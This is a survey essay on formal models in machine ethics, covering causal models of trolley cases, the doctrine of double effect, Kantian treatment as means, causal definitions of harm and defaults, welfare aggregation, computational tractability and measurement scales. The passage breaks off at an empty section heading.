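A causal model has variables, which record what happens, and equations, which determine each variable's value from the others. The user sets the action variables directly. To find out what would have happened otherwise, the user performs an intervention, replacing a variable's equation with a chosen value and recomputing everything that depends on it. X is a but-for cause of Y if both happen and an intervention that removes X also removes Y.

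Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, use such models in HERA, a software library that checks a robot's options against several moral principles. In their trolley case, a bystander can throw a switch ($T$) that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person ($D_1$) instead of five ($D_5$):

$$D_1 := T, \qquad D_5 := \neg T.$$

The one person's death has a utility of −1 and the five people's deaths have a utility of −5, while their survival has utilities of +1 and +5 respectively. Throwing the switch is a but-for cause of the one person's death and the five people's survival.

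In the footbridge case, a man stands on a bridge over the track and only his body can stop the trolley. Lindner and colleagues don't encode this case, but their notation allows it. Let $P$ be pushing him and $M$ his being hit and killed:

$$M := P, \qquad D_5 := \neg M.$$

The numbers of deaths are the same as before, but now the man's death lies on the path from the act to the rescue.

These equations leave out the trolley. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) criticizes models in which pulling the lever kills people directly. If a hitman shoots one of the people before the trolley turns, such a model may still attribute that death to the bystander who pulls the lever. In a safer model, the lever moves the trolley, and the trolley kills whoever is still alive on its track.

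A modeller must also decide whether omissions can be causes. HERA has a separate variable $R$ for refraining, which doesn't appear in the equation for $D_5$. Removing $R$ by an intervention leaves $T$ false and the five people dead, so refraining causes nothing. Lindner and colleagues intend this result because they hold that refraining may let harm happen but never directly causes it. If they had written $D_5 := R$, refraining would cause the five deaths. The bystander must either throw the switch or refrain, so both equations predict the same deaths for each option. Someone who thinks there is a moral difference between killing and letting die has to build it into the equations.

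### Double effect, clause by clause

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, permits some acts with bad effects as long as the agent doesn't aim at those effects. HERA's version permits an act if it meets five conditions:

1. The act itself has a utility of at least zero.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends some good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
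5. The utilities of the consequences that the act causes add up to more than zero.

Throwing the switch meets every condition. The act is neutral, and the bystander intends only to save the five. The one person's death isn't a means, because the five would still survive if an intervention kept him alive. The sum is positive, at $-1 + 5 = 4$. Pushing the man has the same sum, but the five die if an intervention removes $M$. His death is therefore a means to their survival, so the push fails the fourth condition. HERA's utilitarian principle permits both acts because it only compares totals.

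The same condition prohibits a care robot from falsely telling an old man that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. His false belief is bad, and it is a means to improving his health.

In HERA, the modeller lists the agent's intentions, and the program doesn't infer them. If the list for the push contains only the push and the rescue, the act passes the condition on intended harm, and only the causal condition rules it out. Some versions of the doctrine of double effect omit intention. According to the survey *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), Berreby and colleagues forbid an act if it is intrinsically bad, if it has a bad effect that leads to a good one, or if its overall effects are bad. These rules distinguish the switch case from the footbridge case, but they don't distinguish a bystander who throws the switch to save the five from one who throws it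 because he hates the man on the side track.

It's unclear how the doctrine applies to refraining. In HERA, refraining causes nothing, so there is no good consequence to intend and the sum isn't above zero. Taken literally, the conditions forbid the bystander from doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues instead mark the doctrine as not applicable in their table of verdicts, but elsewhere write that it permits refraining.

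### Treating someone as a means

Kant's Formula of Humanity, which requires treating people never merely as means but always also as ends, needs more information than double effect does. Lindner and Bentzen's *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds a list of goals for each act and a record of which events are good or bad for whom. An act treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none harms them. The act is permissible if everyone treated as a means is also treated as an end.

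Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of treating someone as a means and leave the modeller to choose between them. The narrow definition requires that the act, or something it causes, both affect the person and help to bring about the goal. The broad definition requires only that a consequence of the act affect the person. The narrow definition permits throwing the switch, because the death on the side track contributes nothing to the rescue. The broad one forbids it, because the act affects the man and has no goal that benefits him.

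The Kantian principle and double effect each permit acts that the other forbids. If Bob amputates his own leg to survive, double effect strictly forbids the act because he uses a bad means. The Kantian principle permits it because the goal benefits the person he harms. If Bob gives Alice flowers only so that Celia will be happy to see her pleased, double effect permits the gift, since everyone gains. The Kantian principle forbids it unless Alice's happiness is also one of Bob's goals. Lindner and Bentzen accept that this requirement is demanding, since a taxi passenger would need to have the driver's earnings among their goals.

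Neither definition condemns Bob for letting Alice drown, because refraining again causes nothing. Lindner and Bentzen account for Kant's duty to help others by adding a rule that the agent should choose, from the permissible acts, one whose goals benefit the most people. They find no way to condemn a man who wastes his talents, another of Kant's examples, because he enjoys being lazy and uses nobody in doing so.

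The verdicts also depend on where the modeller records a harm. In the trolley model, the man on the side track is harmed by his death, whereas in the false-promise model the lender is harmed by the act of borrowing itself. If the modeller recorded the man's harm as coming from the act of throwing the switch itself, the narrow definition would forbid the act even though the story was the same, because the act would then both affect him and bring about the goal.

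### Whether the pusher intends the death

The footbridge model above has one variable for the man's being hit and killed, but only his body is needed to stop the trolley. One can split the variable into being hit ($H$) and dying ($M$):

$$H := P, \qquad M := H, \qquad D_5 := \neg H.$$

If an intervention keeps the man alive after the trolley hits him, the five still survive, so his death is no longer a means to saving them. Being hit is a means, but it isn't bad in the model if the modeller assigns utilities only to deaths. The push then meets all five conditions, and HERA permits it.

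Philosophers call this the closeness problem. Philippa Foot raised it in 1967 with a story about potholers trapped in a cave by a fat man stuck in the exit. If they blew him up to escape, it would be absurd for them to claim that they only meant to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect.

An easy repair is to give being hit a negative utility, because it hurts. This works in the footbridge case but not in HERA's boat case, where a boat will sink and drown all four people aboard unless the crew throw the biggest overboard. Being out of the boat isn't bad in itself, and HERA permits the crew to throw him. Lindner and colleagues explain that throwing him isn't a but-for cause of his death, since he would have drowned anyway. Joseph Halpern's more refined definition of causation also allows other facts to be held at their actual values when applying the but-for test. If the boat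 stays afloat, as it actually did, the man dies only if they throw him, so throwing him does cause his death. HERA would still permit the throw, because the man's absence, not his death, keeps the boat afloat.

*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a person can intend one thing without intending another, even when they know the two always go together. Without this distinction, a model of the switch case in which the five survive exactly when the one dies would imply that the bystander intends the death by intending the rescue. A similar difficulty affects oblique intent, which *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) formalises. Oblique intent covers outcomes that follow almost certainly from the agent's plan or from something the agent intends. It sensibly includes the passengers' deaths when someone destroys a plane for the insurance money,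 even if that person claims not to have intended them. But the death on the side track is almost certain too, so counting it as intended would remove the distinction that double effect was meant to draw.

William FitzPatrick proposes that people intend a harm if what they intend constitutes that harm, as being blown to pieces constitutes being killed. A modeller could represent this by using one variable for both the intended event and the harm. That requires a theory of when two descriptions refer to the same event, and being hit by a trolley isn't obviously the same event as dying.

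In his 1989 repair, Warren Quinn objects to deliberately involving people in something because their involvement serves one's purpose, when they are harmed as a result, whether or not one intends the harm. On this view, the push is wrong however one splits the variables, since the pusher needs the trolley to hit the man. Throwing the passenger overboard is also wrong, at least if that counts as harming him. In HERA's terms, Quinn's idea is close to the narrow definition of treating someone as a means, with the extra condition that the person is harmed, which would make Bob's flowers permissible. Quinn's seems the easiest of these repairs to program, though it gives up the traditional focus on intended harm.

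### Two models of people's judgements

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, argues that people analyse moral cases unconsciously, much as they analyse the grammar of sentences. His model turns a description of a case into an action tree. The trunk runs from the agent's bodily movement through the means to the goal, while side effects branch off. Drawing the tree requires knowing the order of events, their causes, which events are good or bad, and whether anyone touches another person without consent. The model then applies prohibitions on battery and homicide, borrowed from law, to the tree. In the footbridge case, the battery is on the trunk even if the death is on a branch, so Mikhail avoids the closeness problem in roughly the way Quinn does.

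Mikhail's rules sort acts into categories such as permissible and forbidden, and he argues that the results match common intuitions about a range of cases. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite experiments by Hauser and colleagues with 19 trolley problems as evidence that people use double effect (*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, 2017). But a rule that gives only a category can't predict that more people will approve of saving five than of saving two.

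*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) models how an observer infers an agent's intentions from an act. The program takes an influence diagram, which is a causal model with added nodes for the agent's decisions and for what the agent values, and finds the plan with the highest expected utility. An outcome counts as intended if removing it from the diagram would change that plan, and as a side effect otherwise. The full definition uses the smallest such sets of outcomes. Since an observer doesn't know what the agent values, the program starts with probabilities for different desires, including a wish to kill, and updates them based on the act.

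If $q$ is the resulting probability that the agent intended harm, and $\Delta$ is lives saved minus lives lost, the predicted degree of permissibility is

$$0.8\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(0.3-q)}} + 0.2\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3\Delta}}.$$

For a bystander whose action saves five people and kills one, this gives 0.87 if he certainly intends no harm and 0.16 if he certainly intends harm.

The closeness problem greatly affects the model's prediction. In the loop track case, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley will hit the five unless the man on the loop stops it. Under the model, the bystander intends the trolley to hit the man but not to kill him. If only killing counts as harm, and the bystander bears the man no ill will, the prediction is 0.87. If being hit counts too, it is 0.16. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that being hit counts, which fits Mikhail's finding that people judge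 the loop less permissible than the ordinary side track. Frances Kamm designed her doctrine of triple effect to allow turning the trolley onto the loop. She distinguishes acting *because* the man will be hit from acting *in order that* he be hit.

To test the model, the researchers asked 100 people about 11 versions of the trolley case, with one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother on each track. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, and a version with three free parameters instead of five still reached 0.95. However, all 11 versions used the ordinary side track, where hitting one person does not help to save anyone else. Participants suspected an intention to kill mainly when the act saved no more people than it killed, or when it killed the brother. The correlation therefore shows that the model captures how people infer ill will, but provides little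 evidence about how they judge someone who uses a victim as a means.

Intention also depends on what the agent believes, as *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) emphasises. A modeller may therefore need one causal model of the world to determine what an act caused and another of the agent's beliefs to determine what the agent intended by it. The modeller must also define blame. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), the bystander is fully blameworthy for the death on the side track even though he didn't intend it, because the measure of blame doesn't include intention.

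### Harm and the default

According to a common definition, an act harms people if they would have been better off without it. A problem arises when a man dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, so by this definition the heart attack apparently did him no harm. The definition also implies that Batman harms Robin if he considers giving him golf clubs but decides to keep them.

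Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add two things to a causal model. One is a utility $u$ for each outcome, and the other is a default utility $d$. An act with outcome $o$ harms a person if

- $u(o) < d$, and
- doing this rather than some alternative causes $o$ rather than a better outcome $o'$.

Cause here has Halpern's refined sense, which solves the problem of the heart attack by holding fixed the fact that the cannonball killed nobody. The man then lives if his heart doesn't fail. The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have led to something worse than $o$.

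Because of the default, Robin isn't harmed by not getting the golf clubs. He had no reason to expect them, so $d$ is his welfare without them and he isn't below it. Withholding a tip from a waiter has the same causal structure and can have the same utilities. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, Beckers and colleagues set the default at receiving one, so the diner harms the waiter. In parts of Europe, the default is no tip, so there is no harm. Robin's default would also change if he were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season.

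Whether an act counts as harm, or as strict harm, also depends on which alternatives the model includes. Suppose a self-driving car steers into a fence and injures Bob to avoid a worse crash with a stationary vehicle. If its only alternative was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but not strictly. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered to safety. If he would have, adding that option makes the harm strict. Whether a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm has harmed her depends partly on whether the model includes a way to pull her out without breaking it.

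The same three authors measure the amount of harm in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), which they later expanded. Relative to an alternative outcome $o'$, the harm is

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\big),$$

and the harm of the act is the largest such value. If a tip of $x$ dollars has a utility of $x/100$, the default is 20 dollars, and a diner with only 5 dollars leaves 1, the harm is $0.05 - 0.01 = 0.04$. Nobody has to give more than they have, and a tip of 20 dollars or more does no harm even if the diner could afford more.

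The choice of default can also reverse a medical decision. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery brings full health (1) with a probability of 0.9 and death (0) with a probability of 0.1. With a default of 1, the formula gives an expected harm of 0.45 for medication and 0.05 for surgery, so a doctor who minimises harm operates. The paper's figures are instead shortfalls from the default, 0.5 and 0.1, which also favour surgery. If the patient is used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery still has an expected harm of 0.05, so the doctor prescribes the medication.

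### What could justify one default

Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and think reasonable people can disagree about it. Their examples use several different standards.

Custom sets the default for tipping, but it can't set the default in every case. If employers customarily underpay some group of workers, one more underpaid worker in that group would be at the default and so wouldn't count as harmed.

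Harm can also be measured against what would happen if the agent did nothing or followed some standard course. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, uses a default action of this kind. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Compared with doing nothing, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms the 10% who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues object that, by this measure, a doctor who treated no one would harm no one. They set the default at being cured and compare all the options, which puts the harm at 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2.

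But they seem to need the do-nothing default themselves. In another of their examples, a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five dying patients. They set the default at everyone's current state of health and conclude that leaving Billy alone harms no one. But under their definition it harms the patients, because death is worse than their current state and the transplants would have prevented it. If health is worth 1, their present illness 0.5 and death 0, leaving Billy alone does 0.5 of harm to each patient, or 2.5 if one simply adds the harms up, compared with 1 for killing him. For leaving Billy alone to harm no one, the patients' default has to be death, which is what happens if the hospital does nothing.

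Measuring harm against a fixed level such as good health would avoid switching standards, but then anyone who could easily restore a stranger's health and didn't would be harming that stranger. Some consequentialists would welcome this result, but most people who distinguish harming from failing to help would not.

The natural reason for treating the two medical cases differently is that patients have a claim to an available treatment but not to Billy's organs. Entitlement also explains the golf clubs and perhaps the tip. It is probably the best justification for a default, but the modeller then needs a theory of what people are owed before the program can detect harm. A moral theory that explains people's rights by the harm of violating them can't supply one, because the explanation would be circular.

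Evidence about how people choose defaults doesn't remove the difficulty. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which people chose differently between identical gambles in high-reward and low-reward contexts. A shifting default would explain this, but so would a shifting utility function. Even if people's defaults do shift, the experiments don't show which default a hospital should use.

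## Who is counted and how far ahead the model looks

Even with a settled definition of harm, a model needs a list of the beings whose harms and benefits count. The instruction "maximise welfare" doesn't provide one. It also leaves open whether the model represents beings individually or in groups, how far ahead it traces the effects of an act, and whether a benefit next year counts as much as the same benefit today. Stenseke notes that consequentialists disagree about whether outcomes matter for a limited set of individuals or for all sentient beings, and about whether only immediate outcomes matter or all outcomes for eternity. A program's design settles these questions even if its builder never considered them. For example, a program that adds up welfare over a table of people for the next 10 years gives zero weight to anyone missing from the table and to anything that happens after those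 10 years.

### Total and average welfare

Total and average utilitarians both want to maximise welfare, but they can disagree about policies that change how many people exist. Assume for now that numbers can measure welfare, and suppose that 100 people each have a welfare of 10 and a policy would add 10 more people with a welfare of 5 each. The total would rise from 1,000 to 1,050, so a total utilitarian would favour the policy. The average would fall from 10 to about 9.5, so an average utilitarian would oppose it.

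Ranking options by total can give a different result from ranking them by average only if the number of people counted differs between the options. With a fixed number of people, the average is the total divided by a constant, so the two rankings are the same. A builder who tests a program only on fixed populations could therefore replace a sum with a mean and never notice a difference.

Both versions have unwelcome results. On the total version, 1,001 people with a welfare of 1 are better than 100 people with a welfare of 10, which is a small case of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On the average version, if 100 people have a welfare of −10, adding 10 people at −5 counts as an improvement because it raises the average to about −9.5, even though it creates ten more miserable lives. The program must also specify when the average is taken. If it averages over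 whoever is alive at the end, painlessly killing the 10 newcomers in the original example brings the average back up to 10.

Some philosophers would count only the people who will exist whatever we choose. The newcomers then don't count, so if the policy doesn't affect the first 100 people, it is neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

### Breadth, depth and regret

Kanwal and colleagues have a framework in which several of these choices are explicit. They represent a moral situation as a graph. Each node is a morally relevant being, and a link means that one being's state directly affects another's. The welfare of the whole system at time $t$, written $U(s(t))$, is a sum of terms for single nodes and terms for linked pairs. The true moral value of a course of action is

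$$M^* = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, U(s(t)), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later periods count for less. If each period is a year and $\gamma = 0.97$, one death now weighs as much as about 21 deaths a century from now.

No real agent can compute $M^*$ for every course of action, so agents simplify. They may merge beings into groups, in which case they must treat all members of a group alike. The *breadth* $b$ of a representation is its number of nodes plus its number of links. Its *depth* $H$ is the number of periods the agent looks ahead. Kanwal and colleagues suggest the cost limit

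$$\alpha b + \beta b H^p \le B,$$

where $B$ is the agent's budget and the other letters are constants, with $p$ at least 1. The more detail an agent represents, the less far ahead it can look. *Regret* is the value $M^*$ of the best course of action minus the value of the one the agent chooses.

Kanwal and colleagues' worked example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates, and a connector through whom extreme views reach the moderates. Welfare falls as people become more polarised and as linked people disagree more. A moderator can sanction only the extremists, or both the extremists and the connector. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment that slowly spreads, especially from the connector. The table gives the value of each option, with the better one in bold. Kanwal and colleagues report the first three rows, and the last comes from rerunning their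 equations with a lower discount factor.

| Periods counted | $\gamma$ | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 2 | 0.9 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| First 10 | 0.9 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| All | 0.9 | **−0.634** | −0.955 |
| All | 0.7 | −0.37 | **−0.29** |

A moderator who looks only two periods ahead also sanctions the connector, with a regret of about 0.32. Kanwal and colleagues treat this as a mistake due to limited computation, since the agent has the right values but misses the backlash. In the last row, where $\gamma = 0.7$, sanctioning the connector is right even for an agent with unlimited computing power, so the discount factor is part of the moral standard. Kanwal and colleagues set it at 0.9 without saying why. Some discounting is mathematically convenient because an undiscounted sum over infinitely many periods may be infinite for every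 option, but that doesn't justify choosing 0.9 over 0.7.

Grouping can improve or worsen the moderator's decision. Putting the connector in the same group as the extremists prevents the moderator from sanctioning the extremists alone, and the regret of 0.32 remains however far ahead the moderator looks. Merging the two extremists into one group and the two moderates into another avoids this problem and can improve the decision. For example, let $\alpha = \beta = p = 1$ and $B = 50$. The full graph has five nodes and six links, so the budget limits the moderator to a depth of 3, and the moderator wrongly prefers to sanction the connector. The grouped version has three nodes and two links between them, so the same budget allows a depth of 9, which is enough to reveal the backlash.

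Kanwal and colleagues describe breadth as the scope of moral concern, but under their definitions an agent with little breadth lumps beings together without ignoring any of them. Every being in the true graph belongs to some group, and its welfare still enters the sum. The modeller decides whether animals or future people count at all by choosing who is in the true graph before the calculation starts. The choice of who counts also matters in this example. If only the polarisation of the two moderates counts, sanctioning the connector is better even with $\gamma = 0.9$ and an infinite horizon.

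### Is the framework neutral between theories?

Kanwal and colleagues represent the familiar ethical theories as different ways of coping with a limited budget. They admit that these versions are caricatures, and say they aren't arguing for any particular values or theory. Their act utilitarian maximises the discounted sum as far ahead as the budget allows. The deontologist does the same after excluding acts that break a rule, while the contractualist maximises the discounted welfare of the worst-off individual.

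Regret always compares the chosen act with the one that maximises $M^*$, which is the utilitarian's objective with an infinite horizon. Suppose a choice affects two people for one period, and one option gives them 10 and 1 while the other gives them 5 and 4. The contractualist chooses the second, with a regret of 11 − 9 = 2. More computing power would not reduce that regret, whereas the utilitarian's regret disappears as the budget grows. A deontologist has regret whenever a rule excludes the option with the highest sum. Kanwal and colleagues also define moral progress as lower expected regret on the same budget, so by their definition a society could progress just by dropping its rule against killing one person to save five.

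If $U$ is open to interpretation, the theories can share an objective for some values, but the formula limits what $U$ can express. A modeller who cares about promises can include a penalty for breaking them. Suppose that the penalty is 100 and $\gamma = 0.9$. The penalty for a promise broken 44 periods from now is worth only about 0.97 today, so the agent should accept a gain of 1 today in exchange for breaking it. With a larger penalty, the same problem arises for promises broken later. The formula therefore can't express the view that promises bind absolutely. It also can't express average utilitarianism when the size of the population varies, because each person's contribution to the average depends on how many others exist, and $U$ contains only terms for individuals and pairs.

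So the framework is neutral about what makes a life go well, but not about how to combine well-being across people or over time. People who accept a discounted sum can still use it to compare shortcuts, but it doesn't support the suggestion that utilitarians and contractualists may be approximating the same ideal.

### Which problems are too hard to compute

Looking further ahead costs computing time, and Stenseke collects results on how much. Whether a problem is easy, intractable (too slow for large cases) or undecidable (beyond any general algorithm) depends heavily on the assumptions:

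| Problem | Assumptions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the best of $n$ acts | The agent can look up the value of each act | Easy: $n$ look-ups |
| Find the best set of acts | As above, but a set may be worth more or less than the sum of its members | Intractable: $2^n - 1$ sets |
| Find the best sequence of acts without repeats | The order matters too | Intractable: grows like $n!$ |
| Find the probability of an event from a network of causes | The network can have any shape | NP-hard, even approximately |
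| Plan while seeing only part of the situation | Finite horizon | Decidable but PSPACE-complete |
| Plan while seeing only part of the situation | Infinite horizon | Undecidable |

Computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Four acts give 15 sets and 64 sequences, which a computer can check instantly.

The intractability result for sets comes from assuming that their values follow no pattern, so any set the program hasn't checked might be the best. If a set's value is the sum of its acts' values, the program can just choose every act with a positive value. Likewise, exact inference in a network of causes is fast when each event depends only on the one before it, and in many networks that are nearly tree-shaped. But a modeller who simplifies the network to speed up inference may leave out a cause that matters.

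In the last two rows, changing the horizon turns a decidable problem into an undecidable one. A builder can often avoid this by accepting an approximate answer. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and welfare in each period lies between −1 and 0, the periods after the first 66 change the infinite sum by less than 0.01, so a program can ignore them and still estimate the sum to within that margin. It might be unable to tell which of two options is better if their values differ by less than that.

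These results also bear on the common view that rules are easier to compute than consequences. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extended ethical principles from single acts to whole plans. Stenseke reports from the 2020 journal version that checking a plan against a deontological principle takes time proportional to the plan's length, whereas the utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete. The check for principles based on avoiding harm is co-NP-complete, so as far as anyone knows it is intractable too.

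Part of this difference comes from what the program has to check under each principle. To check a rule, it searches the plan for forbidden acts. To check that a plan maximises utility, it has to establish that no other plan is better. A utilitarian program that only had to check whether a plan produced at least a certain amount of welfare could simulate that one plan and add up the result. The rule-following program also relies on someone having already specified which acts are forbidden. Stenseke makes the general point that rules are quick to apply only if someone already has the knowledge needed to state them well.

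### Standards of rightness and decision procedures

Many utilitarians won't be troubled by this. Stenseke acknowledges that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard for what makes acts right, not as a strict procedure for choosing them. Intractability doesn't refute that standard, because if one of a billion possible plans produces the most welfare, it does so whether or not anyone can find it.

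The objection that morality can't require what people can't do depends on which kind of ability "ought" requires. An agent can perform the best plan even if they can't identify it, just as someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can turn the dial to the right numbers but can't open the safe on purpose. Intractability threatens the standard only if "ought" requires the ability to do what is best on purpose, and in that case people often have no duty to do it.

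In his Moral Tractability Thesis, Stenseke argues that a theory meant to guide action should pose only problems that its followers have the resources to solve, and that any theory that fails this test should be revised. This is reasonable for the part of a theory that gives advice. It is less convincing for the standard for judging that advice, which we need in order to compare one piece of advice with another. A builder can, for example, run two quick methods on cases small enough to solve exactly and see which comes closer to the best result by that standard.

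The standard alone is not enough to build a model, because applying it is intractable. Someone also has to choose a procedure, and under utilitarianism it may even be right for people to deliberate using a different theory, if that would produce more welfare.

An undefined standard is a more serious problem. Suppose a model has an infinite horizon and no discounting, and one policy yields 1 unit of welfare per period while another yields 2. Both totals are infinite, so comparing them can't show that the second policy is better. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the theory itself needs a different way to compare infinite futures.

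### The argument from the halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, argues that some machines can't be moral agents because of the halting problem, Turing's result about programs that may never stop. His targets are machines that learn their moral principles from data and then reason with them. The argument has four premises:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation, and in time. If it fails to decide and its old plan simply continues, it isn't acting morally.
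2. A machine makes a moral decision by asking whether an act has some moral property and is consistent with all its earlier commitments.
3. Nobody can understand the principles such a machine has learned well enough to know in advance whether it will reach an answer.
4. By Turing's theorem, no separate "Moral Checking Machine" can determine whether it will.

He concludes that nobody can guarantee that the machine will always reach a decision, so it isn't a moral agent. In his example, a military drone has decided to strike an air base, and then civilians gather beside the target. If the drone never finishes reconsidering, it carries out the strike without having decided to go ahead.

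Turing's theorem doesn't support the fourth premise as Passamonti uses it. The theorem is that no single checker can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. We can still prove that particular programs always stop, and for many the proof is easy. If the drone compares two options against three commitments, and each comparison takes a limited number of steps, it finishes after six comparisons. Learning the commitments from data needn't change this. A simple neural network carries out the same fixed number of operations on every input, whatever its weights, so we know when it will finish even if its reasoning is impossible to understand.

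A builder can also add a timer to any program, so that it stops after a million steps and returns a default such as "abort". Passamonti seems committed to a time limit anyway, because his first premise requires decisions in time. Whether the drone will answer within the limit is then decidable, because the checker can run a copy of the program for that many steps.

Passamonti could answer that a default isn't a real decision. That may be right if moral agency requires the agent to have weighed the new information, but then the objection is about what counts as deciding and no longer depends on the halting problem. People would also have trouble meeting that condition. Passamonti says that a human operator would always decide, even if only to continue, but people freeze under pressure, and nobody can guarantee that a given operator won't.

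Passamonti's conclusion also doesn't follow from the lack of a guarantee. A machine might decide correctly every time even if no one could prove beforehand that it would. Passamonti says that his argument doesn't imply that all of the drone's decisions will be incomputable. So the argument would at most show that we can't be certain the drone will decide, which is a reason for caution about deploying it.

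Models that handle finite cases or stop after a fixed time face the practical difficulty Stenseke describes. The program will stop, but it may not have found a good answer by then, and the builder has to choose what it does in that case. Aborting protects the civilians near the air base, but it would be the worse default if the drone were intercepting a missile aimed at a hospital.

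## What kind of scale values are measured on

The totals and averages in the previous section require welfare to be measurable in numbers. Which calculations a program can sensibly do with those numbers depends on what they represent. Places in a race, for example, don't show how far apart the runners finished, so adding up places gives no information about their times.

Measurement theorists classify scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information:

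| Scale | Permitted change | What one can compute | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Which of two things ranks higher | Places in a race |
| Interval | $u \to au + b$, with $a > 0$ | Also which of two differences is larger | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | $u \to au$, with $a > 0$ | Also how many times larger one thing is | Length |

Calling 20 °C twice as warm as 10 °C makes no sense, since the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F. But a rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as a rise from 20 °C to 30 °C on either scale.

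Total utilitarians need a fixed zero if their options differ in how many people exist. In the earlier example, adding 10 people with a welfare of 5 to 100 people with a welfare of 10 raised the total. An interval scale allows us to subtract 6 from every welfare value. Adding the 10 people then lowers the total from 400 to 390, so the total utilitarian opposes the policy. To avoid this, the modeller has to decide which lives count as zero, usually those that are neither good nor bad for the people living them. The problem doesn't arise when every option has the same number of people, because subtracting 6 from everyone's welfare lowers every total by the same amount.

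### When numbers can represent a ranking

Numbers can represent a ranking of finitely many options exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.

Counting how many options each option is at least as good as, including itself, gives suitable numbers. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A's count can't be lower than B's. If A is strictly better, its count is higher, because it includes A itself, which B's count does not. Infinite sets of options need a further condition.

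*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a failure of transitivity with a program that selects military targets. Striking A would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B would destroy an ally's tank, and striking C would destroy a religious site. If the program ranks A as worse than B, B as worse than C, and C as worse than A, no numbers can represent its rankings, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. There could still be a respectable reason for each ranking. Completeness can also fail, if neither of two options is better and they aren't equally good either, a possibility discussed later.

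Numbers found by counting are only ordinal, so adding them can give meaningless results. Suppose option X is high on welfare and low on autonomy, option Y is medium on both, and a program adds the two scores for each option. Which option gets the higher total depends on the numbers assigned to low, medium and high, and an ordinal scale fixes only their order.

| Code for low, medium, high | X | Y | Verdict |
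| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 0, 1, 4 | 4 | 2 | X |
| 0, 3, 4 | 4 | 6 | Y |

All three codes preserve the order of low, medium and high. X wins if the step from medium to high is larger than the step from low to medium, but the order alone doesn't determine which step is larger. If nurses tick "low", "medium" or "high" on a form and a programmer stores the ticks as 0, 1 and 2, the programmer has assumed that the steps are equal.

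An interval scale for each value isn't enough, because steps in welfare must also be comparable with steps in autonomy. If the program codes welfare as 0, 1, 2 but autonomy as 0, 10, 20, Y wins 11 to 2. Choosing these relative sizes amounts to choosing weights, which the next section covers.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

The same difficulty arises between people. In the earlier example, one option gives Ann 10 and Ben 1, and the other gives Ann 5 and Ben 4. A utilitarian chooses the first option, while the contractualist's rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, known as maximin, selects the second. The table shows the effect of rescaling the numbers.

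| Change to the scale | First option (Ann, Ben) | Second option (Ann, Ben) | Sum favours | Maximin favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10, 1 | 5, 4 | First | Second |
| Add 10 to Ben's numbers | 10, 11 | 5, 14 | First | First |
| Triple Ben's numbers | 10, 3 | 5, 12 | Second | Second |
| Take the square root of everyone's | 3.16, 1 | 2.24, 2 | Second | Second |

Adding 10 to Ben's numbers can't change the utilitarian's verdict, which depends only on whether Ann's loss in moving from one option to the other is larger than Ben's gain. Utilitarians therefore need to compare welfare gains and losses across people, but with a fixed population they don't need to know who is better off. Maximin requires knowing who is better off but not by how much, so an ordinal scale is enough as long as everybody is on the same one. This is why taking square roots reverses the utilitarian's verdict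 but not maximin's.

Some economists have denied that comparisons between people mean anything. If they are right, neither rule can settle a conflict between Ann and Ben. A builder can't avoid such comparisons by setting each person's best available outcome at 1 and their worst at 0, because this treats everyone as having the same amount at stake. If there are only two options and Ann and Ben prefer different ones, each option totals 1, so the options tie even if Ann would lose her life and Ben a parking space.

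### Turning duties into a ranking of outcomes

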